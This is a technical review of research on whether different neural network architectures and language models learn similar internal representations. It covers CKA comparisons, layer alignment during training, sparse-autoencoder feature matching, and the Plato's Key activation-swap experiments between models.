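*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a 2026 workshop study, compares small two-layer transformers with two-layer LSTMs and GRUs of matched capacity on five artificial tasks. LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. The tasks cover modular arithmetic, formal languages and associative retrieval, in which the network has to recall the item that appeared earlier with a given cue. The researchers trained each network from eight random seeds and averaged the CKA scores for every pair of layers.

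The seeds also provide a within-architecture baseline. Two LSTMs with different starting weights won't have a CKA of 1, so an LSTM and a transformer shouldn't be expected to either. If two networks of the same type score 0.8 and two of different types score 0.6, only the drop of 0.2 could be due to architecture. The study uses a normalised convergence index. A simple index of this type would divide the second score by the first, giving 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This ratio still includes chance similarity. If untrained networks already scored 0.4, subtracting that from both scores would lower the index to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

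LSTMs and GRUs consistently resembled each other more than either resembled the transformers. The gap was especially clear on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two types, which includes "([])" but not "([)]". To predict which closing bracket may come next, a network has to store the last bracket still open. On this task the index was 0.90 between the two recurrent types and 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks.

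The low index on the bracket task may partly reflect a comparison of good solutions with poor ones, and not only a difference in how transformers solve the task, because the recurrent networks performed substantially better than the transformers under the fixed training procedure. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) avoids this problem by training GRUs, LSTMs and two-layer transformers on number tasks until all of them exceed 99.99% accuracy before comparing them. With this approach, some networks may need much more training than others.

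CKA between architectures also stayed moderately high when all the networks performed near chance, so the score doesn't require a shared solution. For example, if two networks have learned nothing about nesting, each might represent the four brackets as perpendicular vectors of equal length that depend only on the current symbol. The networks would then have the same Gram matrix, up to scale, and their CKA would be 1.

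Linear probes can expose such a case. A probe could recover the current symbol from either network, but after a closing bracket it could not recover which earlier bracket is still open. The workshop study trained probes on every layer and concluded that CKA is most informative alongside probe accuracy, task performance and the within-architecture baselines. The study can attribute differences between networks to architecture, in that this training procedure produces different networks from different architectures. It can't determine whether the networks differ because the architectures favour different solutions or because some architectures learn the task more easily.

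### How neighbouring layers align during training

Architecture may also affect how weights develop. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, a 2026 conference paper, follows six language models from four families through training and measures how closely the dominant directions of feed-forward blocks in adjacent layers match. Layers of one model share coordinates, so researchers can make this comparison directly.

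There is more than one way to do so. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, compare the same side of neighbouring matrices. For matrices that read from the residual stream, they take the cosine between the leading input directions and ignore its sign:

continuity = average of |v₁(layer l) · v₁(layer l + 1)|

For matrices that write to the stream, they use the output directions u₁ instead. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures whether the leading outputs of one layer fall among the leading inputs of the next:

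forward alignment = ‖UₗᵀVₗ₊₁‖² / k

U holds the k leading output directions, and V holds the k leading input directions. With k = 64 and a width of 4,096, unrelated directions score about 0.016. This paper takes the directions from a linear approximation of each layer's computation, not from single weight matrices.

In all the models in *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, adjacent layers aligned early in training. The alignment began near the output and spread back towards the input. Yunis saw something similar in other networks, where a weak alignment between the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers appeared shortly after training began and then became more diffuse.

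Jeong and colleagues attribute the early formation to the residual connection. With it, the error signal that reaches a layer is the signal at the next layer plus a contribution from the block in between, so neighbouring layers receive similar signals and change in similar directions. In a 16-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, the leading input directions of the gradients of neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.95 before the first update. The cosine for the weights was 0.04 at that point and rose to 0.96 during training. Without residual connections, it reached only 0.36. Their explanation doesn't cover why the alignment starts near the output, though the error signal enters the network there.

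### Why the alignment lasts in some models

The alignment persisted in Pythia and BLOOM but gradually dissolved in OLMo-2 and TinyLlama. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* attributes this to the activation function. Pythia and BLOOM use GELU in a plain feed-forward block, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama use SwiGLU, a gated block with a similar function called SiLU. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) writes the gated design as

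W_out · [ψ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

where ψ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The result would matter for most current models if it held up, since SwiGLU is standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

With only two families on each side, any other property that separates the same pairs explains the result equally well. Training data, tokeniser and method of encoding position are weak candidates, because *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) lists all three as differences between Pythia and BLOOM, yet both keep their alignment. The position of the normalisation step is also a weak candidate, because it differs within the other pair. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes that OLMo-2 normalises after a block, but TinyLlama, which copies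 the design of Llama 2, normalises before it.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. Both SwiGLU models use RMSNorm, which is simpler than the LayerNorm in Pythia and BLOOM. Training length is a bigger concern because the claim is about change over time. Pythia's training set has about 300 billion tokens and OLMo-2's has 5.9 trillion, almost twenty times as many. Pythia's alignment might also disappear if the model were trained for that long. Comparing the models at equal token counts would help settle this.

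Jeong and colleagues' experiments suggest why an activation function could matter. In a version of their digit network without one, starting from very small weights, the alignment reached 0.99 after one pass through the data and fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth. In a purely linear network, the layers' internal coordinates can rotate relative to one another without changing the function the network computes, so nothing keeps them aligned. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. But SwiGLU also contains such a function, so this argument gives no reason to expect SwiGLU models to lose their alignment.

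Some SwiGLU models keep a lot of alignment by other measures. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong and colleagues found an average continuity of 0.80 for the gate matrices, 0.61 for the up projections and 0.70 for the down projections, where unrelated directions would give about 0.01. By forward alignment, a late OLMo checkpoint scored 3.8 times the random baseline and Llama 3.1 8B only 1.2 times. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, test whether the leading directions of one block's linear approximation also fit another block. This coupling is absent before training and grows over the checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 12B, which agrees with the persistence in Pythia. So whether a SwiGLU model counts as aligned depends partly on which directions one compares. A like-for-like comparison is also difficult because a gated block has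 two input matrices and a plain block has one.

A controlled experiment changes only the activation function. Jeong and colleagues trained small gated transformers with 34 million parameters on the same text and measured continuity in the feed-forward matrices:

| Function in the gate | Perplexity | Gate | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU (as in SwiGLU) | 41.9 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| GELU | 41.9 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
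| ReLU | 42.8 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| None | 43.2 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Replacing SiLU with GELU made the two input matrices more aligned and the down projections slightly less aligned. Each row is a single training run, so only the large drop in the gate matrices' alignment without an activation function is fairly convincing. The direction agrees with *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, but all four versions keep the gate, so they can't show whether the gate removes the alignment.

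*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), from the developers of BLOOM, compares a suitable pair of models. One uses GELU and the other SwiGLU, and both were trained on 112 billion tokens of the same text. The SwiGLU model has narrower feed-forward layers to make up for its extra matrix. The average benchmark scores were almost equal, at 42.79 for GELU and 42.95 for SwiGLU, but the comparison did not include alignment. Measuring alignment in such a pair would remove the differences in data and training length. The effect of the gate could be separated from that of the activation function by adding a third model with GELU and a gate, which *Learning Less Is More* uses as a control for a different question.

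### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. In each Mamba layer, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. The layer then updates a state that it keeps from token to token, fading the old contents and adding new ones. Both models use the same tokeniser, have a width of 768 and were trained on the Pile. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, because each Mamba layer combines the roles of an attention block and a feed-forward block.

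To compare features rather than whole layers, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions from a dictionary of 24,576:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths f at zero, so each activation uses only a few directions. Wang and colleagues then ran a million tokens of text through Pythia and Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they correlated its strengths with those of every Mamba feature in every layer and kept the highest correlation.

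| Pythia-160M features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model with another random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Random features, equally many and equally sparse | below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Single neurons matched much less well, with an average correlation of 0.291 against a random baseline of 0.078.

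The first two rows of the table are baselines for the third. Retraining the autoencoders already lowers the average to 0.806, training the model from a new seed lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.044 more. Pythia and Mamba also differ slightly in size, and probably in training settings. These differences would normally make the match worse, which suggests that architecture accounts for no more than the 0.044.

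Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature has about 590,000 candidates there, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia model. As in a search over layer pairs, the extra candidates raise the best score. This biases the comparison in the other direction and may hide part of the effect of architecture. The gap was only 0.02 in the 2024 preprint by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which used a different collection of text and had averages of 0.76 for the second Pythia model and 0.74 for Mamba.

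The best matches were mostly simple features, such as single words or punctuation marks. More complex features had lower correlations even when they seemed to share a theme, because correlation also depends on how strongly the features are active on each token. If two features are active on the same two tokens out of a million, with strengths of 4 and 1 in one model and 1 and 4 in the other, their correlation is only 0.47. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only which tokens the features are active on, so the pair in the example would get a perfect score.

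Matched features also tended to lie at the same relative depth. For instance, a feature for the phrase "more or less" in Pythia's layer 6 matched one in Mamba's layer 12. The correspondence is not exact, however. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's features, those in its first seven layers mostly matched features in Pythia's first three. They suggest that Mamba uses more of its layers for simple features.

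### Induction without attention heads

Features that are active on the same text may still play different roles, so Wang and colleagues also examined how Mamba performs induction. In this task, the text contains A followed by B, and the model must predict B when A appears again. Transformers typically do this with two attention heads. The first copies information about the previous token into each position, so that B's position also contains information about A. When A appears again, the second head finds that position and copies B.

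They used path patching to find Mamba's method. They ran the model on a normal sequence and on one with a different token in place of B, then copied activations from the altered run into the normal one, one path at a time, and measured how much the score for B fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none.

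The information enters layer 17's state one token late. Patching the input to that state had an effect only at the position after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. The convolution could have combined them at B itself, and Wang and colleagues don't know why it didn't. They saw the same delay in a second task, in which the model must identify who receives an object.

Both architectures thus join a token to the one before it and look up the pair later, but they use different parts and do it at different positions. This evidence of shared processing is stronger than the correlations because it comes from changing the activations. But it covers one main task in one Mamba model, and Wang and colleagues do not quantify how similar the circuits are. On artificial retrieval tasks, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found substantive differences between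 architectures in the mechanisms behind their successes and failures.

### Sequential and parallel blocks

A smaller change of architecture can also matter. Most transformers are sequential, with the feed-forward block after the attention block. In Pythia's parallel design, both blocks read the same vector:

x_next = x + Attention(Norm(x)) + FeedForward(Norm(x))

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this affects where fine-tuning changes a model. Billa recorded activations at seven relative depths before and after fine-tuning, computed the Procrustes distance at each depth, and fitted a straight line to the distances. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs, meaning that later layers changed more.

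Later layers may change more only because they receive larger updates. To remove that difference, Billa rescaled the update after every step so that each layer's weights moved by 0.1% of their norm. Among models with up to 350 million parameters, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for sequential models. For parallel models, Billa counts 2 of 8, although a third case was slightly positive, at 0.018. The table gives the slopes for training on next-token prediction.

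| Model | Blocks | Ordinary updates | Equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Results from models of up to 350 million parameters suggest that the late concentration of change is built into sequential models, while in parallel ones it comes largely from the size of the updates. The effect reverses at the next size, where the parallel Pythia-1.4B has a steeper slope than the sequential OPT-1.3B, so results from the smaller models alone are not enough to attribute it to block design.

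The slope also hides differences in how much each layer changed. In Pythia-160M with equalised updates, the distance rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40% of the depth, then fell to 0.48 at the output. A straight line through these points is flat.

Equalising the updates isolates one cause within each model, but OPT and Pythia still differ in their data and tokenisers. Billa acknowledges that a causal claim about block design would need models that differ only in that design. Given the reversal, researchers would have to train such pairs at several sizes, with several seeds at each size.

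## Whether one model can use another model's representations

A high similarity score shows that two models arrange their inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't show that one model could use the other's activations. Swapping activations between models tests this more directly. In *Plato’s Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped single activations between language models and checked whether the answers to factual questions changed accordingly.

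### The swap

A language model normally continues "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The experiment tests whether an activation from another model can change this to "Paris". The model that supplies the activation is the donor, and the one that receives it is the recipient.

1. Run the donor on a text about France and record its hidden state at "France", meaning the vector in the residual stream at that token and a chosen layer.
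2. Subtract the donor's average state over many subjects.
3. Rotate the result, multiply it by a scale factor, and add the recipient's average state.
4. Run the recipient on the prompt about Germany, and put the new vector in place of its own state at "Germany".
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and see which answer the recipient generates.

With z for a state, m for an average, A for the donor and B for the recipient, the new vector is

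z_new = m_B + s · R(z_A − m_A)

R is an orthogonal Procrustes fit. To find it, Cheng and colleagues take both models' states for the same training subjects, subtract each model's average, and put the results in the columns of two tables, Z_A and Z_B. If the singular value decomposition of Z_B Z_Aᵀ is UΣVᵀ, then

R = UVᵀ and s = ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖

The columns of V and U form pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the states vary together. R maps each donor direction to its partner and leaves out the singular values in Σ, so it doesn't stretch anything. The scale s gives the mapped states the same overall spread as the recipient's. When the models have different widths, R also adds or drops dimensions.

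Suppose the donor's average is (1, 1) and its state for France is (3, 1), a difference of (2, 0). If R is a quarter turn anticlockwise and s is 3, the difference becomes (0, 6). Adding the recipient's average of (5, 0) gives (5, 6), the vector that replaces "Germany".

The method relies on a common account of factual recall, in which early-to-middle layers build up a state at the subject's last token, and later layers use that state like a key to look up the answer in the model's weights. This key is different from the keys in attention heads. The swap replaces the key, and the recipient model then does the lookup.

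The study compared 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. It used 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models recalled unaided. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of these facts, chose a layer in each model by accuracy on a second set, and measured transfer on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set. This separation is essential because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, enough to fit the training facts fairly well even if the models were unrelated.

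The procedure does not require the two layers to have the same normalised depth. A swap has to come after the early layers have built the key and before the later ones have used it. Both layers are therefore probably in roughly the first half of their models, but one could be at a depth of 0.25 and the other at 0.5. A successful swap shows that the two models have some compatible layers, but it is not evidence for matching layers by relative depth.

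### How often the answer changed

In the median pair, 41% of the swaps made the recipient generate the donor's answer, with a range of 34% to 46% across pairs. With controls such as random rotations, the rate never exceeded 2.2%.

Even replacing the recipient's state for Germany with its own state for France changed the answer in only 55% of cases. One likely reason is that the states of later words in the prompt already contain information about Germany from the layers below the swap. For the median pair, transfer accuracy was 73% of the accuracy with the recipient's own states.

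| Pairs of models | Number | Donor's state (median) | Recipient's own state (median) | Ratio (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 9 | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| Different families | 11 | 40% | 55% | 75% |

Models from the same family exchanged states hardly any better than models from different families, and no better when measured relative to the recipient's own states. However, ten of the eleven cross-family pairs include Llama 3.1 8B, so the result mostly describes how well that model exchanges states with others. By contrast, CKA in the six-model comparison was far higher between two Llama models than between models from different families.

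Cheng and colleagues also reduced each model's states to 256 principal components before fitting the rotation, which kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Much of the information the recipient uses therefore lies in the directions along which subjects vary most, which are also the directions that dominate CKA. Rotating from one model to a second and then to a third kept 99% of the accuracy of a direct rotation. If each rotation had relied on something peculiar to its pair of models, chaining them should have lowered accuracy much more.

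More flexible maps rarely worked better:

| Map | Pairs where it beat the rotation | Pairs where it was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a general linear map) | 1 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 3 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 13 |

The counts include only statistically significant differences. The last row suggests why plain ridge regression did badly. Least squares minimises the average error, so it shrinks uncertain predictions towards the mean. If the Procrustes similarity between two models' states is 0.6, the least-squares scale is 0.6 times s, and the mapped state for France moves towards that of an average subject. Ridge regression did about as well as the rotation once it had the right scale. The experiment therefore shows that a rotation is enough for this task, but not that the two models' states differ by a rotation.

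It is also unclear how much of the answer comes from the recipient. By the time of the swap, the donor's layers have already added information to its state for France, possibly including something about Paris. The recipient might read out part of the donor's answer instead of looking up the capital itself.

This matters for a further result on "dark memories", facts that a model stores but fails to recall. *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that rotated donor states recovered 18% of them, while control methods recovered at most 1.1%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because the key is ineffective, even when the knowledge is in the weights. This explanation holds only if the recovered answers come from the recipient's weights. Repeating the test with subjects that the recipient has certainly never encountered would help check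 this, because any correct answer would have to come from the donor.

### Weaker transfer between six small models

The informal study of six Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models reached a less favourable conclusion. Its author trained linear probes on one model and used a linear map, fitted on 10,000 general texts, to apply them to the activations of another (the target model). The table gives the accuracy of these transferred probes, with the accuracy of the target model's own probe in brackets where the study includes it.

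| Task | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Sports or other news | 97% (98.6%) | 71% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | about 75% (86.2%) | about 50% |
| Next token | 58.9% (63.4%) | 4.9% (75.3%) |

Guessing gives 50% on the first two tasks. On a fourth task, recognising toxic text, the map between Gemma and Qwen reached 64%. According to the paper, maps between families beat chance but are too weak to be useful in practice.

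Model size probably doesn't explain the contrast with Plato's Key. Granite 3.1 2B is about as small as the six models, but swapping its states into Llama 3.1 8B worked 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Llama's own states.

The choice of layers may matter more. The author used the pair with the highest CKA, layer 18 of 26 in Gemma (normalised depth 0.69) and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen (0.82). Cheng and colleagues chose layers for transfer and looked for a key that the model builds much earlier.

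The maps also differ because Gemma and Qwen have different widths. Ridge regression and low-rank linear maps were used for this pair, while the Procrustes rotation was kept for models of equal width. Shrinkage towards the mean could be especially harmful to a probe, because its threshold is fixed. The mapped activations may all fall on the same side of the threshold, which would push accuracy towards 50% even though the map has preserved the distinction between the classes.

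Fitting the map on general text is a less likely cause. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted a rotation on translated sentences and used it for facts about capitals. Each of their models learned a single language from separate texts, and an audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training data. They put rotated states from an English model into models of German and four other languages, and the English model's answer became more likely in most cases. Making an answer more likely is an easier criterion than generating it, but the result shows that compatible states don't require the same training texts, which the models in Plato's Key may largely share. Like Cheng and colleagues, they found no advantage in more flexible maps, which reduced the error of the fit but were worse at finding the matching sentence.

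Finally, a swap succeeds if the recipient can identify which familiar subject the state represents. Predicting the next token in ordinary text requires much more detail, so some loss is to be expected there.

The 4.9% is still too low to trust. The study gives 10.3% as the most that any map between Gemma and Qwen could achieve, based on how often the models' predictions agree. But the two models' own probes were right 66.8% and 75.3% of the time, so on the same tokens both would be right, and therefore agree, at least 42% of the time. The test probably failed to line up the two models' tokens.

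### Rotating features between training runs

A rotation should work at least as well between two training runs of the same design. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70M with different random seeds, and on tiny transformers that check nested brackets. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's residual stream and used it to reconstruct another's activations. The score, explained variance, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

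Without a rotation, the average score on Pythia ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in most. After a Procrustes rotation, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The rotations were as far from the identity as uniformly random ones would be. This supports the argument that there is no reason to expect separate training runs to use the same directions in the residual stream.

However, reconstruction is a poor test of shared features. In the bracket models, the autoencoder also rebuilt random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, scoring 0.94 to 0.98. Rotated activations from another training run scored only slightly better, at 0.976 to 0.990. Most of the recovery may therefore come simply from the rotation lining up the directions of high variance.

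McCann also checked whether the autoencoder's features were active on the same tokens in both models. For Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, but many features still behaved differently. Wang and colleagues' average of 0.725 for two Pythia models is higher partly because they trained separate autoencoders and searched for the best match to each feature. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) gives stronger support for Procrustes maps. Its maps retrieved the feature for a given concept in a Llama model almost every time.

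Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. The dictionary directions of separately trained autoencoders matched across the Pythia models with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, before any rotation was applied. If a random rotation separates two models, their features should point in unrelated directions, and the best match among 4,096 would have a cosine of about 0.16. The high match may have arisen because all the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and training barely changed it. In that case, the match gives no information about the models, and the dictionary may not describe their learned features well either.

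McCann claims in the abstract that the rotation also transfers steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change a model's output in a chosen way, but the experiments tested only unrotated vectors. On Pythia, these changed the second model's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first model's, which McCann calls inverted transfer. But the measure used, KL divergence, captures only how much the predicted probabilities change, so it can't show that the vector pushed them the opposite way. In the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists steering with rotated vectors among the predictions whose failure could prove the account wrong. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues did map steering vectors between different language models, using a linear transformation.

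### Similar activations on problems that models get wrong

Models that represent a question in compatible ways may still process it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares 14 instruction-tuned models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. It sorts the problems by how many models solved them, then measures CKA and neighbour overlap for all 91 pairs.

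| Problems | Number | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (at most 4 models correct) | 201 | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy (at least 10 models correct) | 224 | 0.830 | 0.584 |

The models' representations were more similar on problems the models mostly failed. CKA also didn't predict whether two models would agree. It was 0.951 on problems where their answers differed and 0.906 where their answers matched. Two models with about 70 billion parameters showed a similar gap between hard and easy problems. Mathematics was an exception, with a lower CKA on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). On common-sense problems, the difference was negligible. The paper suggests that only a few methods lead to the right answer in arithmetic, so models that succeed must use similar ones, but it did not test this.

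The CKA values are unreliable because the study used ordinary CKA, which does not correct for chance similarity. Two layers with participation ratios of 50 have a chance baseline of 0.25 with 201 problems and 0.06 with 800. The untrained versions of the models had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. The paper concludes that training makes models less similar, but chance similarity and structure inherited from the inputs could both have raised the untrained score. The gap between hard and easy problems is more credible because it also appears in neighbour overlap, which has a chance baseline of only about 0.02 here.

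The study also divides each model at the layer where a probe can first predict whether its answer will be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. This would fit well with Plato's Key, in which models share a representation of the subject and then do the remaining computation with their own weights. But the study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

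In another experiment, a probe trained on one model to predict which problems it would solve was 66% accurate on the other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. The paper takes this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it. But a direction that predicts correctness may reflect only how hard the problem is, and a model doesn't need that information to choose an answer.

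### Are developers training copies of the same neurons?

Two days after Plato's Key appeared, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) drew much broader conclusions from it. Trask argues that neural networks are converging on the same neurons and that labs are "spending billions of dollars to create copies of the ~same AI". If 99.99% of the neurons in a new model already exist in earlier ones, developers could transplant those neurons and train only the rest. Trask adds that AI progress would then probably level off once models run out of new concepts to gather.

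Cheng and colleagues moved a hidden state, to which all the earlier layers contribute, and left the weights unchanged. They did not move any neurons. A neuron is one entry in the middle vector of a feed-forward block, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. Very different sets of neurons can produce the same hidden state. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Wang and colleagues found that single neurons matched far less well between Pythia and Mamba than sparse-autoencoder features did.

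McCann's bracket models give nearly the same outputs, and a rotation lines up their activations, but their internals can still differ substantially. The effects of removing each component correlated between models at only 0.52 to 0.69, even after McCann had aligned their weights as well as possible.

The figure of 99.99% doesn't come from the experiment either. The experiment tested only facts that both models already knew, and donor states changed the answer in 41% of swaps. That restriction is reasonable for testing whether the models' states are compatible, but it means the experiment can't estimate how much of their knowledge is the same.

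Nor does the result validate the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that models become more alike as they improve, even across images and text. All 12 models were language models, and larger donors did not transfer better. These are the results for the seven donors that supplied states to Llama 3.1 8B:

| Donor | Donor's state | Llama's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B | 38% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 53% |
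| DeepSeek 7B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41% | 51% |
| GLM-4 9B | 46% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 50% |

Llama's own accuracy varies because each pair has its own set of facts. These results don't support a trend, but seven donors are too few to rule one out, and size is only a rough guide to capability.

The result does support a narrower form of convergence. When two models both recall a fact, their states for its subject are similar enough that a rotation fitted on other subjects often lets one model use the other's state. This is stronger evidence than a high CKA score, because the recipient's later layers have to produce the right answer from the other model's state. However, the test covers only one token, one kind of question and one point in the computation. It also swaps the whole state, so it doesn't identify which features the recipient uses.

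Transferring more than one state is harder, even within a family. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Rouhani, 2026) used linear maps to transfer the keys and values that one model's attention heads compute for every token of a text, so that a second model could continue the text without processing it. In four of six model pairs, the second model kept 73% to 98% of its normal accuracy, but in the other two, accuracy dropped sharply. When mapping from Qwen3 14B to 32B, the best single layer of the 14B model explained 56% of the variance in the 32B model's keys and 32% in its values, while several layers together explained 79% and 65%.

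Such methods can save computation when an application switches between models, but they don't replace training in the way Trask suggests. The donor has to process every new text before it can supply a state, and the recipient can use that state only because it already has its own trained weights.
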